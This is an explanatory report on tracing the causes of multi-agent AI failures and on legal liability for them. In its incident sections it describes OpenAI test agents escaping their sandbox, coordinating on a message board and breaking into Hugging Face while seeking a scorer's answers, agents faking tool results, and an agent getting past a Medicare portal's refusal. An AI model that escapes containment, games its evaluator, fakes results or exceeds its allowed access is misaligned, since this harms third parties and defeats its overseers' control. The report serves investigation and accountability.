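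A language model can act differently each time it runs, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If the task fails in 18 of 20 reruns with B's original request and in 5 of 20 with a corrected one, the original request probably made failure much more likely. The reruns need the same model version, instructions and data as the original run.

Changing one step at a time is a but-for test, so it would clear all three agents on the power line. To find the causes this test misses, the investigator has to change several steps at once. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many to try without knowing roughly where to look.

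### Programs that look for the failing agent and step

Researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause when a group of language-model agents fails at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked which agent made the decisive error in each log, and at which step. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

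Later methods improved on this by making the model reason about alternatives. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It picked the step that experts had labeled as the cause of the failure in 47.5% of the logs from automatically designed systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the baseline. The model predicts the effect of a correction without rerunning the task, so these scores don't show whether the corrections would have worked.

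*AgenTracer* (2025) creates some of its training examples by planting an error in a successful run, so the researchers know the cause without asking an expert. A small model trained on such examples did better on Who&When than much larger commercial ones. For *AgentRx* (2026), Microsoft researchers had people label 115 more failures. They also built a program that checks each step against explicit rules and keeps the evidence for every violation, so a reviewer can examine why the program picked a step.

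However, a failed task does not always have one decisive error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found that several different corrections could each rescue the same failed task. A label that names only the earliest one leaves out the other valid answers, so a method that finds one of them is counted as wrong. When two errors would each have been enough to ruin the task, no single correction rescues it, so neither error is decisive. DoVer tests suspected causes by editing a message or plan and running the task again. In one set of experiments, this turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the suspected causes.

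DoVer's approach works well for an engineer repairing a system, who can accept any correction that works. It is less suited to deciding who was at fault, because the easiest step to repair may belong to an agent that did nothing wrong. For example, the easiest repair might be to make a checking agent catch a false figure that another agent produced.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many had found each other through an improvised message board.

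Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI provided free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It set the scope jointly with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report.

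#### Linking two separate investigations

At first, neither company knew that the other was investigating the same events. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its own agents. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials the next day among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These three independent matches made a connection very likely.

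#### The records and their gaps

The investigators had two main sources, and could not use a third:

| Record | Contents | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which made up over 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere, and may have been able to alter entries before OpenAI copied them |
| Transcripts | Actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agent runs | Most lacked small parts, and none gave the times of individual actions |
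| The main model | – | OpenAI had locked it away, so the investigators could not question or rerun it |

The first transcripts were a poor basis for conclusions. OpenAI had selected these, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found only three, and OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, using the simpler rule of selecting runs that had interacted with the board.

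With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. They linked six more to a particular agent and could not trace the last one. They concluded that their agents had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. An investigator can run this test on any two records that should describe the same events, without knowing how either record was selected.

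To fill in the missing times, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also over-represents the parts of the transcripts where known times are close together. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to the attack within hours, but not to show which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

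Agents had also faked some tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The investigators found only cases that were small, obvious experiments, and they might have missed fakes that agents had hidden well.

#### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

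Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI still describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The independent account by Wijk and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it draws on the agents' recorded reasoning, though the investigators mostly read that reasoning through summaries by other AI agents.

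The investigators could also follow delegated work on the board, because agents gave themselves names and put them in their messages. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and recipients passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. But the coordinator was not a main organiser of the attack, so the number of assignments an agent sent is a poor guide to its part in the harm.

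#### Which causes pass which test

Most agents would fail the but-for test, since hundreds of others were doing similar work. Suppose that any 50 of the 700 would have been enough to cause the harm. Then 650 others would have had to drop out before one agent's participation mattered, so each agent's responsibility is 1/651. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/700. Both figures treat the agents as interchangeable, but a few made discoveries that hundreds of others then used, and nobody knows how soon someone else would have made them.

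The agent that started the main message board probably fails the but-for test too. Other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, and agents at OpenAI had been improvising such boards since May, so the agents would probably have gathered elsewhere without the main board. Starting it can still be a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because the investigator may hold fixed the fact that the other boards were little used.

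Conditions that affected all the agents are more likely to have made the difference. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. This is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks led agents to join the board. But agents also joined more often the longer they worked, and an agent given one of these tasks may work longer, so the figures don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of working longer.

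OpenAI also ran a new test, in which models attacked infrastructure up to 100 times less often, or even less, when they had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Both results suggest that missing safeguards contributed, but neither comes from a rerun of July's events with a thousand agents in contact with one another. The independent investigators did not check either result, because their scope did not include how well safeguards work.

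#### What stayed uncertain

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing and still could not check everything. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception at first missed the faked tool results. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had described the behaviour of the agents in the incident too favourably.

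They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, before the attack was over. The cause was probably something outside the agents, such as a process that shut them down. The stop may have limited the harm more than any decision a person had made up to then. The two reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. It found two according to the independent report and 14 according to OpenAI's.

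The largest gap concerns what caused the behaviour. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing became more frequent during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed it, because the August investigation covered neither question.

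#### Early warnings

The search for causes also leads to people's decisions. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a test whose agents were using an earlier message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

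Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the intrusion, because the agents responsible came from runs that began on or after 7 July. Closing off every way for agents to leave each other messages might have prevented it, but nobody can test this now. Blame depends less on whether these steps would have worked than on what the staff could have foreseen. They knew about a message board and had seen agents attack an internal service, though not yet an outside company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

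## Who is responsible and who pays

Even a complete account of how a harm happened does not settle who deserves blame and who has to pay. The answers can differ. A company may owe compensation for a defect that careful engineers missed, and a manager who ignored a warning may deserve blame even though the employer pays.

### Too many people to blame, or nobody

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Blaming only the person at the top ignores what the others did, while blaming the whole organisation lets every individual escape blame. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. He held officials responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and did not act in excusable ignorance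 or under compulsion, even if others contributed too.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Once a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its manufacturer and its operator may both be unable to do so. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, because nobody can justly be blamed for the harm the machine does.

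In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed that when many individually harmless actions together cause harm, everyone who contributed should by default bear full responsibility, whatever they knew or intended. An example of such harm is four correct programs that together slow down a neighbouring slice of a mobile network. Floridi wanted to give all contributors a reason to improve the network of agents they belong to, and he separated this kind of responsibility from blame and punishment. His proposal ensures that someone is responsible for every such harm, but by default it treats a minor contributor the same as a major one.

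Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the employee who was supposed to watch the road pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly. An operator can make a real mistake and still take too much of the blame. After the Überlingen mid-air collision, by contrast, a Swiss court convicted managers.

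### Replies to the responsibility gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard (2021) argued that responsibility takes several forms, such as explaining one's reasons or accepting the consequences, and that some of these remain available when nobody foresaw the harm. A simpler reply is that vendors choose to release unpredictable machines, and can limit which equipment an agent controls even if they can't predict its actions. This reply is convincing when the vendor could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not the exact action. It is weaker when a conflict arises unexpectedly between two agents whose vendors had never heard of each other.

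Others want to close the responsibility gap before anything goes wrong. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps, in blame, moral accountability, accountability to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. They recommended designing systems so that at least one person involved understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. For agents that share a battery, this would mean naming who must test them together, who must keep their data up to date, and who must decide disputes.

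### An arbiter with 30 seconds

Suppose the operator of a town's battery receives a one-line message on a stormy evening: "Cost agent requests 300 kW discharge; power-cut agent objects." The operator can approve or refuse, and if they do neither within 30 seconds, the discharge goes ahead. The message omits the storm warning that prompted the objection. The operator approves after 20 seconds. When the grid fails two hours later, the battery is nearly empty and a pumping station stops.

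Under Thompson's test, the operator contributed, because refusing would have kept the battery charged. But the operator did not know about the warning and had no time to look for it, which is a good excuse. The people who chose the summary, the time limit and the default lack that excuse, since they could have taken weeks to consider them. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here, because the people who designed the task had control over how little control the operator would have.

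Floridi's default is harder on the operator, who starts out fully responsible and has to point to what the screen showed to be relieved of responsibility. A junior employee may find that difficult when managers want an explanation. Assigning duties in advance works better, provided that each person can carry out their own. Someone with 30 seconds and one line of text cannot "check that every discharge is safe". The operator could fairly be required to refuse when the summary gives no reason for an objection, if refusing is safe and nobody punishes it. The system's designer would have to show both agents' reasons, and the employer would have to allow enough time.

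Small changes in the facts alter this judgement. An operator who could see the storm warning on a second screen deserves some blame for approving. An operator who had complained about the summaries for months deserves less blame than one who had stopped reading them.

### The main routes to compensation

Negligence is one of several bodies of law that can apply to such an accident. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. A court would ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the same line of text, and whether a reasonable employer would have allowed only 30 seconds.

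English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), a contractor negligently cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on the metal it could have melted during the rest of the power cut.

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes, even if its engineers took reasonable care. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective, not merely that it was involved in the accident.

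In the law of agency, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it has no legal personality. An employer is normally liable for negligence that its employees commit at work, so a deployer would be liable for the negligence of an arbiter it employs. Someone harmed by a faulty program needs another basis for a claim against the deployer, such as the deployer's own carelessness in choosing or supervising the program.

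Software can commit its owner to a contract. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a company's program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange had reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That made sense because the program followed fixed rules. This test will be harder to apply to a language-model agent, which composes offers that no programmer wrote.

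Contracts also divide losses between companies in advance. A vendor can promise to reimburse an integrator for losses from certain faults, or it can cap what it will pay. These terms generally don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them.

If several parties cause the same loss, many legal systems hold them jointly and severally liable. The claimant can then collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party can seek contributions from the others. In England, courts set the contributions at whatever is just and equitable given each party's responsibility.

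### England and California

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published guidance on how English law applies to AI. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The guidance, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It doesn't bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but it may carry weight because judges and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

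The taskforce considers existing law flexible enough for most disputes. AI systems cannot be liable, so a court must find a person or company that is. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that contracts will remain the main way of allocating risk, and that disputes will usually be about negligence where contracts offer no protection. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, a summary of the statement, says developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee.

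Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement covers two doctrines that matter when many parties contribute, material contribution and non-delegable duties, more fully than the draft did. Under material contribution, a party can sometimes be liable for helping to cause a loss even if the claimant can't prove that the loss would have been avoided without that party's involvement. This could help a claimant when three agents overload a power line and any two would have been enough. Under non-delegable duties, a hospital can't escape certain duties to its patients by giving the work to a contractor, and it could face the same argument if it gives the work to software.

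California took a narrower step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a vendor can still argue that an integrator ignored the vendor's manual. The claimant still has to prove negligence or another basis for liability.

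### The European Union's rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, whether or not it comes in a device, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A vendor who knows that its cost-saving agent will share a battery with an agent that prepares for power cuts therefore can't rely only on testing its own agent in isolation.

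The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
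- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If the technology is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, the court must also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers responsible for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and one that has paid can seek contributions from the others. But if the manufacturer of the complete product agreed by contract not to seek a contribution from a small software company that supplied it, it is bound by that agreement. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone outside the supply chain, such as an operator, contributed to the damage.

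The directive protects only individuals. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used exclusively for work, and damage to data that the victim doesn't use professionally.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that suffer a loss therefore still depend on each country's rules on fault and evidence.

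### One flooded house and five parties

Suppose the stopped pumping station leaves a private house under water, with damage of €60,000. An investigation finds that the house would have stayed dry if any of the four companies had avoided its mistake:

| Party | Contribution | Likely basis of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's vendor | The agent used an old forecast without checking its age | Defective component, negligence |
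| Power-cut agent's vendor | The agent marked the storm warning as routine, although its manual promised an urgent alert | Defective component, breach of contract |
| Integrator | Its summary left out the warning | Defective combined system, negligence, breach of contract |
| Deployer | It allowed only 30 seconds and ignored two complaints from operators | Negligence |
| Arbiter | Approved the discharge | Negligence, if a reasonable operator would have refused |

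In an EU country, the owner would probably do best to sue the integrator under the Product Liability Directive, if all the products are new enough. The integrator made the combined system, and the two agents are its components. The owner could argue that people are entitled to expect a system for resolving conflicts to show the arbiter a storm warning. The integrator can't reduce the payment by pointing to the arbiter's approval or the deployer's time limit. It could deny that the summary was defective, but it would then have to explain how anyone could decide properly with so little information.

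The vendors may be liable too. The power-cut agent is meant to prevent damage, and under the directive courts must consider whether such a product failed to do so. But a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from the design of the combined product or from the integrator's instructions. The power-cut agent's vendor has a good defence if it can show that the agent sent an urgent alert and the integrator's software downgraded it.

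The deployer is probably not a manufacturer, because it only uses the system. If it had combined the two agents itself for its own use, it could count as a manufacturer. As a user, it faces a negligence claim, and the ignored complaints are strong evidence against it. The arbiter would probably not be liable, since a reasonable operator might have made the same choice given the same line of text. Even if the arbiter was careless, the owner would normally claim against the employer.

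Suppose the courts assign 40% of the responsibility to the integrator, 30% to the deployer, 20% to the cost agent's vendor and 10% to the other vendor. The owner can still collect the full €60,000 from the integrator. The integrator then seeks €18,000 from the deployer, €12,000 from the cost agent's vendor and €6,000 from the other vendor, leaving €24,000 as its own share.

If the cost agent's vendor is bankrupt, the other parties have to cover its €12,000. If they divide it in proportion to their own shares, the integrator pays €30,000, the deployer €22,500 and the other vendor €7,500. Without joint and several liability, each party would owe only its own share and the owner would receive €48,000. If the cost agent's vendor is instead a small company whose contract protects it from the integrator's claim, the integrator would bear the €12,000 itself and pay €36,000 in total.

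A bakery next door would find it harder to recover its losses. Suppose it loses €3,000 of frozen dough and €10,000 in sales during the power cut. The directive doesn't cover the dough because it is business property. In an English negligence claim, the bakery might recover the value of the dough but probably not the lost sales, for the same reason as the factory in *Spartan Steel*.

How much of its own losses the deployer can recover depends mainly on its contract with the integrator. If the deployer spends €50,000 on repairs and the contract caps the integrator's liability at €10,000, the deployer may have to bear the other €40,000. English courts can strike down some caps as unreasonable. No cap agreed between the two companies can limit the homeowner's claim under the directive.

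In England the homeowner would rely mainly on negligence, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods but probably not software supplied on its own. In California, AB 316 would prevent all four companies from defending themselves by arguing that the agents acted autonomously. Each party at fault in a California negligence case can be made to pay all of the economic losses, such as repairs, but only its own share of compensation for distress. If a vendor that was 20% responsible were bankrupt, an owner with a $10,000 claim for distress would receive $8,000.

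### If the logs are missing

Suppose the homeowner can't get the messages between the agents, and knows that the battery was empty but not which program failed. If the integrator has the logs and refuses to hand them over, an EU court must presume that its product was defective. If the integrator never kept any logs, it has nothing to disclose, so this presumption may not apply.

It may then matter whether the law required logs. The directive's preamble lists a product's lack of legally required logging as an example of a violation that leads to a presumed defect. An integrator that ships a high-risk system without logging would therefore be in a weak position once the AI Act's duties for such systems apply. But if only the power-cut agent counts as high-risk, the duty may not cover the cost agent. The owner would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases and show at least that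 a defect was likely, for instance by proving that the battery was discharged despite a public storm warning.

Courts in England and the United States have older ways of dealing with missing evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a goldsmith refused to return the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had brought him. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced them. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels on its ships, and a former employee claimed the noise had damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view his evidence generously, because the employer's breach of duty had left him without measurements.

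The California Supreme Court went further in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each shooter to prove that he had not caused the injury. The same reasoning could help a homeowner who can show that both vendors were careless but not whose agent caused the loss. It would help much less if only one vendor was careless and nobody knows which.

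Proving fault doesn't always require direct evidence from inside the agents. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that a court can infer fault from the circumstances when an autonomous car runs a red light. An empty battery on a stormy night is weaker evidence of fault, because discharging it may have been reasonable given what was known at the time.

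Missing logs can also change how the loss is divided among the companies. Under joint and several liability, the homeowner can collect the full damages from the integrator without proving each company's share of the fault. The integrator must prove the other companies' shares to recover money from them, so it has a strong financial reason to log every exchange between the agents, even where no law requires it. Logs also protect the arbiter, who may have no other way to prove what was on the screen.

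### Whether liability rules assume a single agent

Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog that current rules assume one developer, one deployer and one AI system. When a coordinating agent chooses other companies' agents while it works, no person has selected that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. In her view, rules about components don't fit this case because they assume that the manufacturer selected the parts in advance, and rules about principals and agents don't fit because they require someone who authorised the action. She adds that courts can't divide fault between several developers without a record of what passed between their agents.

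The first objection is serious, but EU law partly answers it. The Product Liability Directive covers components that a third party connects to a product, if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. A company that lets its coordinating agent hire other agents has arguably consented to whichever ones it selects. Courts have not yet decided whether consent can be that general.

On the second objection, Srinivasan points out that AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But the law applies to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm, so all three could lose it. A claimant can also argue that a company was careless to let its agent delegate tasks without limits, even if no person authorised each step.

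The objection about records is the strongest, although it combines two problems. Courts need detailed records to divide a loss between companies, but a victim can often recover in full without that division. The victim does need enough evidence to connect at least one defendant to the harm. If the agents left no trace, even the rule from *Summers v. Tice* doesn't help, because the victim can't tell whom to sue.

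The taskforce's view that existing law suffices is therefore convincing for cases like the flooded house. An integrator combined the agents, a deployer chose to use them, and ordinary rules about defects and carelessness apply to both. The view is less convincing when agents interact without anyone having combined them. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The defendants there are obvious because the case involves one agent and one user. Suppose instead that two customers' agents keep reacting to each other's bookings until the system crashes. Each agent may have behaved acceptably in tests, neither customer did anything careless, and there is no integrator. The gym might be unable to recover its losses from anyone.

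Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs whenever one agent hands work to another, verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One of her options is a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. This would suit the case of the flooded house, since the integrator could most easily have noticed the conflict. It would not help with the two booking agents, because neither coordinates the other. Logs and identities would help in both cases, but the gym would still need a legal basis for making someone pay.

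Stricter liability could provide that reason, but the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. He expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. That pressure will be weaker for emergent conflicts, because a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen them. This argument should become less persuasive as more conflicts become public.

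### The Medicare portal incident

Liability rules also depend on the injured party finding out about the harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal had refused it certain information, and the agent got around the restriction, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed their past behaviour and discovered the break-in.

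The public learned about the incident 97 days after it happened. Documents that the government released in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show where much of that time went:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident. |
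| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, notices the email almost 36 hours later. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been informed. |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public. |

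OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it notified anyone in the government. The government then took nine days to inform its senior officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the break-in, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

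OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An apology to parliament is a form of public accountability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear AI could erode. But the apology came only after OpenAI had chosen to disclose the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to give such notifications, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

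Compensation law would have done little to speed up the disclosure. A government that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue, and the direct harm was small. Criminal law also fits the case poorly. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and OpenAI maintains that the incident was unintentional. Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, though its publisher, HeadTopics, is a news aggregator.

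On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, including on companies that fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by the incident tracker Bot Mutiny. Such protections could encourage early reports, but they should not shield a company from claims by people it has harmed.

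The parliamentary committee wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Disclosure would then depend less on the companies' judgement. But the government has not published the review's full report, so outsiders can't check how well it explains the government's nine-day delay.

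The review also suggests a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. It would apply to a company responsible for developing the model that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. As described, the offence covers only the model's developer. In the case of the flooded house, it would not apply to an integrator that hid the storm warning or a deployer that allowed 30 seconds for the decision, unless they had also developed the model.
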